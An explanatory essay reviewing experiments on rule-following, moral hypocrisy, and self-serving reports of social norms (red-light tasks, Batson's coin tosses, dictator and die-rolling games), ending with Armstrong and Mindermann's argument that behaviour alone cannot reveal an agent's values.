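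The share of participants who chose to wait rose from 35 to 56 percent as the share of people who disapproved rose from at most 20 percent to more than 80 percent. It rose from 28 to 56 percent as the share of other people following the rule increased over the same range. About a fifth of participants waited in every scenario, and about a third never did. Roughly 30 percent waited only once enough other people disapproved or complied, and the rest showed no consistent pattern.

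After adding data from a repetition of the experiment, Gächter and colleagues estimate that 22 or 23 percent of people follow the rule unconditionally, which they call a lower bound on respect for rules. In the main task, 57.8 percent waited, so it seems that roughly two in five of those who wait would do so regardless of other people. But each participant considered either other people's disapproval or their conduct, not both. Someone who would wait even if everyone else broke the rule might not wait if nobody disapproved of breaking it, so the share who would wait in both cases could be below 22 percent.

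### Seeing others break the rule

In a further experiment, participants did the task once alone and then again, either alone or alongside one to six other circles that replayed the moves of earlier participants. Of those who did the second round alone, 77 percent waited at the red light, compared with 55 percent of those who saw six others go through it. Seeing everyone else wait made little difference.

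Gächter and colleagues also report a "bad apple" effect, in which a single rule-breaker among rule-followers noticeably reduces conformity, but the evidence is mixed. In the supplement, conformity fell by 3 to 8 points compared with doing the task alone, and none of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But an analysis of all the groups together found that when every other circle obeyed, people obeyed more than the share of rule-followers alone would predict.

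Seeing others break the rule also made going early seem more acceptable, without making waiting seem much less appropriate. After watching six rule-breakers, 42 percent of raters called going early at least somewhat appropriate, compared with about 10 percent of those who had seen nobody. At least 87 percent still called waiting appropriate.

### Adding a charity and a penalty

The final experiments added the missing reasons to obey one at a time. In one version, going early cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two others kept the donation and added a chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings from the task, 10 percent in one version and 90 percent in the other. Each version had a separate group of participants, who faced the five scenarios.

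| Version | Waited in the task | Chose to wait in every scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 55% | 27% |
| Donation at stake | 61% | 39% |
| Donation and 10% risk of penalty | 62% | 41% |
| Donation and 90% risk of penalty | 78% | 57% |

Going early earns about 17 points and waiting about 7. If going early carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, it is still worth 15.3 points on average, so a self-interested participant would go. At a 90 percent risk the average falls to 1.7 points, and the same participant would wait.

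The last version therefore resembles the shop with the camera, where following the rule is also in the person's interest. If none of the added reasons put anyone off waiting, about 70 percent (55 in 78) of those who wait under the 90 percent risk would also have waited in the basic task. The share who chose to wait in every scenario, 57 percent, also no longer measures respect for rules, because money alone gives people a reason to wait whatever others do.

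### Respect for the rule or obedience to the researcher

People who wait in the basic task might respect the rule, but they might also be deferring to the researcher, trying to produce the result the researcher wants, or failing to notice the cost of waiting. Four referees raised these and other possibilities in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, which includes replies from Gächter and colleagues.

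Inattention is the easiest explanation to test. Before starting, the participants who had to answer questions calculated that they would earn 5 points if they waited and finished in 15 seconds, and 16 if they went early and finished in 4. The lower rate of waiting in this group suggests that some people in the other group waited without thinking about the points they would lose. But inattention can hardly explain why 57.8 percent still waited after doing the calculation.

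One referee wondered whether participants had expected the light to change sooner. If so, they should have stopped waiting once they knew how long it took. Among people who answered the questions and then did the task three times alone, 50 percent waited the first time, 63 percent the second and 59 percent the third.

Mechanical Turk workers might also have feared a bad rating, which could cost them future jobs. Gächter and colleagues replied that the questions about earnings presented going early as a permitted choice, and that students in the laboratory, who had no ratings to protect, waited about as often. However, the experimenters knew who the students were, which gave the students a different reason to worry. The computer recorded every move in both settings, and a referee contrasted this with die-rolling experiments, in which nobody can prove that a particular person cheated. The researchers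 admitted that they had no hard data on whether fear of consequences mattered.

The researchers addressed the possibility that participants obeyed because they wanted to help the study. They replied that participants could not know whether the researchers hoped for obedience or disobedience. The recruitment notice mentioned only a study on decision making. But the instructions and the pop-up message both state what the researcher has asked for, so a participant can know this without guessing the hypothesis.

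Gächter and colleagues accept that obeying the rule is a kind of *experimenter demand effect*, in which people change their behaviour to do what the experimenter seems to want. They argue that this is what they set out to study, because every rule demands something. In his signed referee's report, Kimbrough pointed out that he and Vostroknutov had already made a similar argument, asking why people would care about an experimenter's demands unless they cared about norms.

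This is good evidence that many people obey a stated rule at a cost to themselves and without a practical reason. It does not show whether they are respecting the rule itself or deferring to the person who stated it. The five scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations, because the experimenter made the same request in all of them. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found no link between rule-following and respect for authority as measured by a questionnaire. That is some evidence against deference, but a general attitude to authority may not predict how people treat a researcher who is paying them.

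### Changing who sets the rule

If people wait out of deference to the researcher, they should wait less often when someone else sets the rule. Suri, Gächter and colleagues tested this in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (2026) with 8,340 Americans between May 2024 and April 2025, before and after the presidential election. Participants watched 20 coins disappear, one per second, and could stop at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds.

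When the experimenter set the rule, 57.8 percent of participants followed it. The rate was 52.6 percent when the rule came from a supporter of the participant's own party and 52.3 percent when it came from a supporter of the opposing party. A rule from a political opponent would have given people an easy excuse to disobey, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. Compliance was about five points higher when the experimenter set the rule, which suggests that the researcher's authority adds only a little.

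Of the participants who felt close to the person who set the rule, 55.7 percent complied, compared with 50.3 percent of those who felt distant. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, and people who felt distant also had less favourable attitudes to rules in general, so distance may not be the cause.

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, gave the same task to 977 Americans. They told some that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and others that another user of the recruitment website had. Before starting, participants had to correctly identify who had chosen the rule. Waiting cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Compliance was 64.3 percent when the rule came from ChatGPT and 63.9 percent when it came from a person. Participants' beliefs about what others would do and approve of were much the same in both groups. Few people would expect a chatbot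 to mind being disobeyed, so participants probably didn't wait out of consideration for whoever made the rule.

In both studies, however, participants read the rule in the researchers' instructions on the researchers' website, and a computer recorded what they did. They may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow the rule, no matter who had chosen it. A better test would compare what participants do when the researchers endorse the rule with what they do when the researchers say they don't mind whether anyone follows it.

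## Tossing a coin in private: endorsing fairness and favouring oneself

Participants who went through the red light broke the rule openly, since a computer recorded every move. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people a chance to break a rule while seeming to follow it. He wanted to know whether people who endorse fairness try to be fair or only to look fair.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each participant had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant. The better task gave a chance of winning $30 in a raffle, while the other was dull and paid nothing extra. According to *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, by the philosopher Maureen Sie (2015), participants made the decision alone behind a closed door, knowing that they would not meet the other person, who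 would never learn that anyone had chosen.

In the first study, the experimenters did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was moral. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), people who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

In the second study, the experimenters told participants that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and provided a coin they could toss. Ten of the 20 tossed it. Nine of those ten took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't toss it. Among those who took the better task, the people who had tossed the coin rated their decision at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for the people who hadn't.

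### Counting cheats without catching them

Someone who takes the better task after a private toss may have won it honestly. But a fair coin should favour the tosser only about half the time, and the chance of it doing so at least nine times in ten is about 1 percent. If c is the proportion of tossers who would ignore a loss, the expected share who take the better task is

share = 1/2 + c/2

The half who win the toss keep the better task, and a proportion c of the half who lose take it anyway. Nine of the ten tossers took the better task, which gives an estimate of 0.8 for c. About five of the ten probably lost, and four of those five took the better task anyway. Ten tosses are too few for a precise estimate, and a 95 percent confidence interval for c runs from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

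Some of the tossers who won would have cheated if they had lost. If eight of the ten tossers were ready to ignore a loss, about four of those eight would have won and had no need to cheat. A tosser who took the better task therefore had about a 4 in 9 chance of having cheated, but an 8 in 9 chance of having been ready to.

Later researchers found ways to identify individual cheats. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) had an observer secretly watch the tosses through a tiny opening in a covered window and read the results from coloured labels on the coin. This let them test whether honest winners explained the tossers' high moral ratings. They did not fully explain them, because cheats rated their decision at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without tossing. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), 211 students could use a computer draw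 that was presented as random but always gave them the worse task, so any student who made the draw and then reported the better task had cheated.

### What the participants' judgements add

In the first study, nearly all the students who took the better task declined to call their choice moral. They therefore probably did not think it fair for whoever chose first to take the better task, though an observer who saw only the assignments might suppose that they did. Their judgement is fairly credible, because people have less reason to invent a judgement that counts against them than one that flatters them.

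The same reasoning makes the ratings in the coin study less credible, because a high rating did flatter the person who gave it, and some of the people who gave one had cheated. The experimenters had also just told everyone that an equal chance was fairest, so the cheats must have known the standard, but they could have repeated it without accepting it.

### Hypocrisy, weakness of will and self-deception

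If someone endorses a fair toss and then ignores the result, we still cannot tell what they intended when they tossed the coin. Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, distinguish two motives that could lead to this. In *moral hypocrisy*, a person wants to appear moral without making the sacrifice that being moral requires, and tosses the coin already prepared to ignore a loss. In *overpowered integrity*, a person sincerely intends to be fair but gives up when they see what they would lose. Philosophers usually call this weakness of will.

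Self-deception is a third possibility, and it can accompany either motive. Batson and his colleagues considered two forms of it. People might misperceive what they did, for example by deciding after the toss that heads had meant they would get the better task. Or they might see clearly what they did but avoid comparing it with their standard.

Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, tested these two strategies separately. They first labelled the sides of the coin to show who would get the better task, so nobody could be confused about the result. Participants who tossed the coin still favoured themselves. Next, they seated participants in front of a mirror, which earlier research had found to reduce cheating by making people more self-aware. With the mirror, those who tossed the coin no longer took the better task more often than chance would predict. Among those who did not toss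 it, the share who took the better task fell to 62 percent. Batson and colleagues concluded that people had been avoiding comparing their conduct with their standard.

When the experimenters did not draw attention to the standard beforehand, the mirror led participants to adjust the standard to fit their behaviour rather than the reverse. About a third said there was no morally right way to assign the tasks, and nearly as many said it was most moral to take the better task themselves. Only a few named a random method. Self-interest can thus change the norm people report, as well as whether they follow it.

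The mirror experiments support self-deception less clearly than they may seem to, because two other explanations also predict less cheating in front of a mirror. The mirror could make people feel watched, which would matter to a hypocrite, or it could strengthen the resolve of someone struggling with temptation.

Sie describes two other variations that offer evidence about the participants' motives. When participants knew that the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks, about 80 percent used the coin, but the assignments were no fairer. This looks like hypocrisy, since the audience made people more likely to toss the coin but no more likely to accept losing. When poor performance on a task could lead to electric shocks, only 30 percent used the coin, and everyone took the better task. This drop fits overpowered integrity better than hypocrisy, because a hypocrite is prepared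 to ignore the result of a toss and so has no reason to stop tossing when the stakes rise. Batson and Thompson conclude that both motives occur.

### A coin that nobody can rig

A more direct test is to offer people a coin toss whose result they cannot change. Those who sincerely want a fair procedure should still choose it, while those who toss only to look fair, planning to win regardless, should lose interest.

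Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Moral hypocrisy*, adapted Batson's design to a dictator game with real money. The figures here come from a Tinbergen Institute seminar summary (2013). Of 64 dictators, 26 chose to toss a coin, and all 26 reported the result that favoured themselves. If they had all tossed the coin and reported the result honestly, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 67 million. When other dictators could choose a coin that nobody could rig, only 4 of 32 did so.

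The researchers took this as evidence of hypocrisy rather than overpowered integrity. In the published version (2014), they also argued that people who want a coin only if they can fudge the result are not deceiving themselves. On a questionnaire about values, the dictators who hid their selfishness behind the coin gave more weight to conformity, which the researchers interpreted as a desire to look moral to others. A fourth study in the 2013 version found that this hypocrisy decreased when people were made aware of how common it was.

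Weakness of will may explain some of the cheating. About 41 percent of dictators in one group tossed a coin they could rig, and 12.5 percent in the other chose one they could not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, around 8 of the 26 tossers in the first group would have accepted a binding toss. About four of these eight should have lost and given the money away, but nobody did. So some people who were willing to bind themselves to a fair result probably cheated when nothing bound them, but this estimate depends on the choices of just four people.

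Lin and Miller (2021) argue nearly the opposite in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*: people toss a coin hoping to win without reproaching themselves, and look for an excuse only after they lose. Lin summarizes the results in *We All Want to Be Good*, published in INSEAD Knowledge. In a survey, people expected to be happiest if they won the better task by a toss, rating this 5.91 out of 7, compared with 5.24 for just taking it. In another study, 495 of 804 participants (62 percent) let a computer decide at random who would get a task with a possible $10 bonus, although they knew the result would be final.

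When the random result was not binding, 54 percent still asked for it. Most of those who lost then assigned the tasks as if following the result, but about half of these took the better task for themselves. Other losers cancelled their request after seeing the result and openly took the better task. Winners seldom cancelled, so carelessness does not explain the cancellations. Cancelling makes little sense for someone who asked for the result only to look fair, since it gives up the appearance of fairness. A change of mind fits better, though a hypocrite might cancel out of fear that the computer had recorded the loss.

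The results of the two sets of experiments differ most on the binding toss, which 62 percent chose in one and 12.5 percent in the other. Lin and Miller reminded their participants that people consider a toss the fairest method. Like the people waiting at the red light, some may have done what the researchers seemed to want. Their participants also risked only the chance of a small bonus, while the dictators were dividing money. Both motives probably exist, in proportions that depend on the stakes and on how strongly the experimenter recommends the norm.

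### Whether the cheats accepted the norm

All of these explanations assume that participants thought they ought to give the other person an equal chance, which Sie doubts. She imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up dropped groceries and sees an expensive bracelet on the ground. Tossing a coin for it seems natural if a second helper sees it at the same moment, but if the second helper arrives later, hardly anyone would think that the first had to give them a chance at it. Batson's participants resembled the helper who got there first, because the experimenter had put them in charge and they never met the other person.

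People often say they could have done something morally better without thinking they did anything wrong. The average rating of 4.4 in the first study, just below the midpoint of the scale, fits this reading. Sie suggests that when an experimenter calls a principle moral, people may endorse it and even try to act on it, although they do not accept it in everyday life.

Her objection is strongest for the participants who never tossed. Those who tossed and ignored the result had chosen the procedure themselves, and most of them presumably knew they were departing from it. Even so, the toss was optional, and in another of Lin and Miller's studies people found it easier to justify ignoring a toss when nobody had required it. When someone endorses a fair toss and then cheats, their words and conduct conflict, but an observer can't tell from the conflict alone which is closer to the person's own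 norm.

### What people say they would do

Batson's participants gave their moral judgements after making a real choice. Psychologists more often ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) compared such answers with what people did when they believed the money and the harm were real.

In the real version, 20 participants each received £20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, they could spend up to £1 to weaken a painful electric shock to another person, and paying the full pound cancelled it. At the end, the computer multiplied the money they had left by a random number, up to £200. Each participant first met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock. They then watched what they thought was live video of the other person's hand reacting to each shock, although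 the researchers had recorded it earlier.

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while participants in the real version kept £12.52. Only 7 percent of the readers said they would keep any, but everyone in the real version kept some. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent had predicted that participants would keep less when the situation was real.

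Disbelief in the shocks does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 most convinced participants still kept £11.75 on average. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. The readers had to say whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while the other participants made 20 small decisions and could compromise in each.

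FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three imaginary versions that gave more detail. One was a longer text, and another took people through the 20 rounds on a computer. The third repeated the whole procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but with imaginary money and shocks and no video. People kept more with each added level of detail. The 15 participants in the third version kept about as much as those who had played for real money, and the difference was not statistically significant.

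The selfish choices therefore did not require real money. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that a short description leaves people to imagine the situation, so they fall back on the duty not to harm others. If so, answers to such descriptions are better evidence of the norm people recognize than of what they will do.

Imagined choices do not always make people look kinder than they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes an experiment in which participants could press a button to divert an electric shock from several mice to one. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to do nothing as those who faced it in the laboratory. Participants who generally preferred to judge acts by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button, but this preference did not predict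 what people did in the laboratory.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that people's answers to such dilemmas predict their real conduct mixed. It also notes that many studies observed each person's answers and conduct only once. A single answer or act is a noisy measure of a person, so these studies could have missed a real connection.

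## Rating a pay rule that helps or hurts you: how a stake changes reported norms

Most of Batson's participants judged an assignment they had made themselves. Those who judged it leniently may have held a lenient standard all along, so a high rating does not show that self-interest changed anyone's view. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly giving people an advantage or a disadvantage before asking them what the norm is. The two groups should have held the same views on average beforehand, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the stake.

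### A rule with a winner and a loser

In *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) ran such an experiment with 2,512 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant copied out ten strings of letters and numbers, knowing that a £0.50 bonus would go either to them or to another person who had done the same task. The strings included characters that are hard to tell apart, such as a capital I and a lowercase l, so scores depended partly on luck.

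The researchers then compared each participant's score with someone else's. A participant with five correct strings, for example, saw a comparison either with a person who had four or with a person who had six. Chance decided which, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that they had done better and others that they had done worse. (They could not do this for people with no correct strings or all ten, but leaving those people out does not change the results.)

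Participants next considered a rule that would give the bonus to whoever had copied more strings correctly. They rated how socially appropriate the rule was by Krupka and Weber's method, in which raters try to give the most common answer. The study had three waves. In the first two, raters earned nothing for matching the common answer, and in the third they earned £1. At the end everyone got the £0.50 bonus, whatever their score. These are the average ratings, on the usual scale from −1 to 1:

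| Wave | Payment for matching | Raters | Did better | Did worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 484 | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.009 |
| Second | None | 1,020 | 0.717 | 0.605 | 0.112 |
| First and second combined | None | 1,504 | 0.705 | 0.626 | 0.079 |
| Third | £1 | 1,008 | 0.667 | 0.674 | −0.007 |

In the first wave, which was unpaid, there was no clear gap between the ratings of people who would have lost the bonus under the rule and those who would have won it. The researchers stopped this wave early because the difference was too small for their planned comparison between paid and unpaid raters. They then recruited a larger unpaid sample, in which people who would have lost the bonus rated the rule clearly lower than people who would have won it. The gap is also statistically significant when the two waves are combined, but it disappeared when raters were paid.

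The evidence that payment removes the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The researchers ran the waves one after another instead of assigning people at random to be paid or unpaid, and the paid wave looks much like the unpaid first wave. A test comparing the paid wave with both unpaid waves finds a significant difference, but mostly because of the second wave.

### How much the stake matters

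Neighbouring answers on the scale are two-thirds of a point apart, so a gap of 0.079 is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 people answering one step lower when they stood to lose than when they stood to win. Both groups still rated the rule appropriate on average, so the stake affected only how strongly people endorsed it.

As an illustration only, this gap can be converted into money using the dictator-game estimates, where two points of appropriateness were worth $4.95. At that rate, 0.079 points would be worth about $0.20. But those estimates come from a different group of people, who were dividing $10, and nobody has measured what the British participants would pay to follow a norm about bonuses.

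Even a bias as small as 0.079 could matter to a researcher looking for small differences between norms. Krupka and Weber's comparison of giving and taking relied on a difference in ratings of about 0.2. If only the people who rated one of the two games had a stake in it, the bias could hide or create about two-fifths of that difference.

Researchers might also get nearly the right average without paying anyone, by asking equal numbers of winners and losers. The unpaid winners and losers averaged 0.705 and 0.626, and their midpoint is 0.666, almost the same as the paid raters' overall average of 0.670. Compared with the paid raters, the winners had shaded their answers upwards about as much as the losers had shaded theirs downwards. This method works only if the two biases are about equal, which they may not be elsewhere, and it does not correct any one person's answer.

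### What payment changes

Raters earned £1 for matching the common answer, twice the bonus in dispute, which gave them a reason to put their own interest aside. The same payment might not be enough when a rule is worth far more to them than £1, as a tax or a salary scale would be.

Payment may also have worked by making the task clearer. Before rating, participants answered a question about their task, and 72 percent of the paid group knew that they had to match other people's ratings, compared with 61 percent of the unpaid group. The researchers then told everyone the right answer, but some unpaid raters may still have given their own opinion of the rule. If so, part of the gap in the unpaid group reflects differences in the raters' own opinions rather than distorted reports of other people's.

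Critics of the method have worried that paying raters to agree could distort their ratings. They might settle on any answer that stands out, and thinking about money might make them more tolerant of profit-seeking. Fallucchi and colleagues tested for both effects in a separate study of 1,105 people, who rated behaviour in short stories. Some could earn £1 for each rating that matched the most common one.

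In one story, a doctor ignores a beggar after reading an article that calls this "very socially appropriate". Those words gave raters an obvious answer to agree on, but paid raters hardly used it more than unpaid ones (average ratings of 0.288 and 0.279). In another story, a drug company raises its price when demand grows. Paid raters judged this more harshly than unpaid ones (−0.869 compared with −0.791), the opposite of what the critics feared.

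The researchers had planned to test only for a shift towards tolerance, so they report no effect. But the shift towards harshness was 0.078, which is as big as the gap over the pay rule and too large to put down to chance. None of these raters had a stake in the price of the drug, so payment can evidently move ratings for reasons other than self-interest, perhaps because people trying to match others choose the safest answer.

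### Players, bystanders and the order of questions

In the dictator game, dictators who have just kept the money have the most reason to report a norm that favors them. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) asked 38 dictators and their 38 recipients to rate the possible divisions of €10 after playing, and compared their ratings with those of 38 students who had not played. All raters could earn €10 for matching another rater in the same role.

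Dictators rated keeping everything about as harshly as the other groups did, at −0.86 on average, compared with −0.84 for recipients and −0.81 for bystanders. All three groups rated the equal split between 0.82 and 0.84. Dictators only had to match other dictators' ratings, so if they had expected one another to be lenient about selfishness, they could have been lenient too and still collected the payment.

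With groups of 38, however, the experiment would usually fail to detect a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations, and the gap over the pay rule among unpaid raters was only 0.165. The experiment therefore rules out a large bias among paid raters, but not one as small as that gap.

D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2015), in *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs*, looked for a similar bias in a game about bribery. A firm can offer a bribe to an official, and a citizen can pay to punish them both. For each unit of an accepted bribe, the firm and the official gain three units each and the citizen loses seven. Half of the 204 participants rated the acts before playing and half afterwards, and they earned money for matching others' ratings.

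Whether people gave their ratings before or after playing made little difference. People who had not yet played rated offering a bribe at −0.80 on average. Among those who had played, citizens also averaged −0.80, firms −0.75 and officials −0.65. Only the officials' rating differed significantly from the rating before play, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The officials' milder rating also does not look much like an excuse, because an official's own misdeed is accepting a bribe, and officials rated that as harshly as people who had not played.

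Asking people about the norm first can cause a different problem, since it may remind them of the norm and change what they do. In the bribery game, 32 percent of firms that rated the acts first offered no bribe, compared with 27 percent of firms that did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Citizens who rated the acts first did punish firms more for the largest bribes. Results from dictator games conflict. Krupka and Weber found in 2009 that dictators gave more after answering questions about norms, while Plaß, in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, found no significant change in how much people shared.

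D'Adda and colleagues conclude that researchers who want both ratings and conduct from the same people should ask for the ratings afterwards. This is sound advice when researchers pay raters for matching other raters' answers. Without payment, raters who have already acted have their own conduct to justify, and Fallucchi and colleagues identify this as a situation in which researchers should pay.

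### Personal norms have no answer key

Researchers can pay for accurate reports of a group's norm because they can check them against other members' answers. They have no such check for a personal norm. If they paid people whose stated opinion matched the most common one, people would report what they expected others to say, and the researchers would be measuring the social norm again. A flat payment for answering would not reward honesty either.

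Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2023), in *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, collected both kinds of report from the same 600 people. Participants did tasks that earned money for a joint account, and a randomly chosen half earned at three times the rate of the other half. After dividing the accounts, they rated several division rules from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate). They gave their own moral opinion without payment, and could earn £1 by predicting the most common opinion.

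One rule was to divide the money in proportion to what each person had brought in, including any part due to luck. When giving their own opinion, people with the high rate scored this rule 2.75 and people with the low rate scored it 2.54. When predicting the common opinion, they scored it 2.90 and 2.74, a somewhat smaller gap. For an equal split, which favours people with the low rate, the gap was 0.18 in personal opinions and only 0.05 in predictions.

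In regressions, both gaps in personal opinion were statistically significant and neither gap in the predictions was. But a simpler test found a significant gap in the predictions about the first rule, so payment may have reduced the bias there without removing it. Besides payment, the two questions also differed in whom they asked about, since one was about the participant and the other about everyone.

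The participants seem to have believed their self-serving opinions. After dividing accounts in which they had a share, they divided accounts between two other people, one with each rate of pay, and received £1 whatever they chose. Those with the high rate still favoured the high-rate person, giving that person 55.8 percent on average, compared with 52.2 percent from those with the low rate. In the researchers' analysis, the shift in personal norms accounts for most of this difference.

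If benefiting from a pay rule changed what people think is fair, even an honest answer would be self-serving. An observer could detect the change by asking the same people before and after they learn which side they are on. Erkut and colleagues recount that the economists Rustichini and Villeval asked people for personal judgements of fairness before and after several games. People who had broken their own earlier standard tended to revise it to fit what they had done.

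Participants in the study of pay rates expected this bias in others. When asked to predict each group's opinions, they correctly said that people with the high rate would be keener on counting luck and people with the low rate would be keener on equal splits, but they overestimated both differences. Those who predicted larger differences did not divide the money any more evenly themselves.

People might also adjust a personal opinion to please the listener, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. In *Measuring norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) tried to provoke this bias by letting outside monitors punish people in connection with a variant of the dictator game, which gave some people a reason to misreport their beliefs about the norm. The effect was small and not statistically significant.

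Fallucchi and colleagues looked for a milder form of the same pressure. They showed 1,497 men a photograph of either a male or a female researcher and asked them to predict how other men would rate various acts, such as sexist behaviour at work. In a preliminary test, men had expected women to disapprove of these acts more than men do. The men weren't paid for accuracy, so those who saw the woman could have predicted harsher ratings to suit her without losing money, but the two groups' predictions were almost identical. An interviewer in the same room might have more influence than a photograph.

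Biased personal opinions can also bias a measure of the social norm. In a common two-step method, people first give their own opinions without payment, then earn money for guessing others' opinions. Plaß found that payment made these guesses more accurate. But a guess counts as accurate when it matches the unpaid opinions, so if a shared interest has shifted those opinions, the payment rewards people for predicting the bias. Fallucchi and colleagues advise against the method when raters have a stake.

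### Deciding that everyone lies

People with something to gain can also keep their view of the norm but convince themselves that hardly anyone follows it. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2023), in *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply*, looked for both strategies in people's beliefs about honesty. The figures come from the 2019 working paper, *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*.

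American participants rolled an electronic die and reported the result. Reporting a five earned $0.25 and any other number earned nothing, and the instructions said that the researchers could not trace the roll. Before rolling, participants read two opposite statements about an earlier, similar study and earned $0.25 if they picked the true one. Some had to pick whether most people in that study had lied for their own benefit, and others whether most had said that such lying was OK. In fact, most people had been honest and 83 percent had disapproved of lying.

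Everyone knew how the die game worked before choosing a statement. But only half knew that they would soon play it themselves.

| Statements were about | Knew they would play | Chose the statement that excuses lying | Later reported a five |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most people did | Yes | 62.7% | 40.5% |
| What most people did | No | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| What most people approved of | Yes | 39.4% | 40.2% |
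| What most people approved of | No | 34.9% | 38.0% |

Knowing about the game made people much more likely to say that most others had lied, but had no significant effect on what they said about approval. What people believed about others' conduct also seems to have mattered for what they did next. Among those who had said, before they knew they would play, that most others were honest, only 15.4 percent reported a five, close to the rate of about 16.7 percent expected from honest players.

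Beliefs about approval restrained people far less. Just under a third of those who said that most people disapproved of lying reported a five, whether or not they had known about the game. Many of them must have stated the norm correctly and then broken it, like the coin-tossers who endorsed a fair procedure and ignored its result.

Bicchieri and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which some people are always honest, some always lie when it pays, and the rest follow the norm only if they think it is in force. For this last group, the norm is in force when most people are honest and most people disapprove of lying. Such a person lies if

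μ > θ · p

Here μ is the money to be gained, θ is the discomfort of breaking a norm that is in force, and p is the probability the person assigns to the norm being in force.

A further experiment with 300 people estimated p. Of those who learned that most people in an earlier study had not lied, 77 percent concluded that most also disapproved of lying. Of those who learned that most people disapproved, only 48 percent concluded that most had been honest. Suppose someone can gain $0.25 by lying, and the discomfort θ is equivalent to losing $0.40. If they believe most people are honest, their expected discomfort is 0.77 × $0.40, or about $0.31, and they tell the truth. If they believe only that most people disapprove, their expected discomfort is about $0.19, and they lie.

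This would explain why people distorted only one of the two beliefs. Believing that most others are honest makes it harder to lie, so a person who wants the money has to drop that belief. But a person can believe that others disapprove of lying and still suppose that they all do it.

People who know they are about to play may assume that others did what they would do themselves. Those tempted to lie would then overestimate how much others lied, even if they weren't looking for an excuse. This could explain part of the result, but not why people who had formed their belief about others' conduct earlier later lied so much less than everyone else.

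Paying for accuracy did not prevent the distortion, even though choosing the wrong statement cost as much as a lie could earn. Payment may have worked better for ratings of the pay rule because those raters had no later decision to justify. A reward for accuracy encourages people to report what they believe, but it does little if they have already convinced themselves of something convenient.

What someone says about approval is therefore fairly good evidence of the norm, at least when they are paid for accuracy, but poor evidence of whether they will follow it. What they say about other people's conduct is better evidence of what they will do. But it is much less reliable as evidence of how others behave if the speaker already knows they could profit from the same conduct. For example, a clerk's claim that everyone on the street pockets excess change is more reliable if the clerk makes it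 before finding any in the till.

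## Armstrong's proposal to treat people's answers as evidence of their values

An observer who sees a clerk pocket excess change when the camera is off will usually conclude that the clerk cares more about money than honesty. This assumes the clerk is reasonably good at getting what they want, but the clerk might value honesty and give in to temptation, as some of Batson's coin-tossers may have done. To infer people's wants from their actions, an observer has to separate those wants from their mistakes.

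Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their irrationality, however much of it an observer sees. They work on AI safety and were concerned with machines that learn human values by watching people. Armstrong then turned to what people say about themselves for further evidence, beginning with their expressions of regret.

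### One clerk, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns the agent's wants into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skills, habits and biases. The result is the agent's *policy* π, which specifies what the agent does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find R, but does not know p. Take a clerk who always returns excess change on camera and always keeps it off camera. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit this clerk:

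| Planner | On camera: reward for returning / keeping | Off camera: reward for returning / keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the act with the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Perfectly anti-rational: picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Indifferent: returns on camera and keeps off camera, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The rational clerk wants to do exactly what they do. The anti-rational clerk wants the opposite and fails every time, while the indifferent clerk wants nothing and acts from built-in habit.

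The indifferent planner also gives a one-line proof that every reward function fits every policy. Since this planner ignores rewards, any other values could replace the zeros in the table. The clerk could love honesty above everything, or care only about collecting stamps, and still behave the same way.

The ambiguity about rewards described earlier was milder, because watching the same agent in different environments could remove most of it. Here the observer already knows what the clerk would do in every situation, so watching the clerk further would not reduce the ambiguity.

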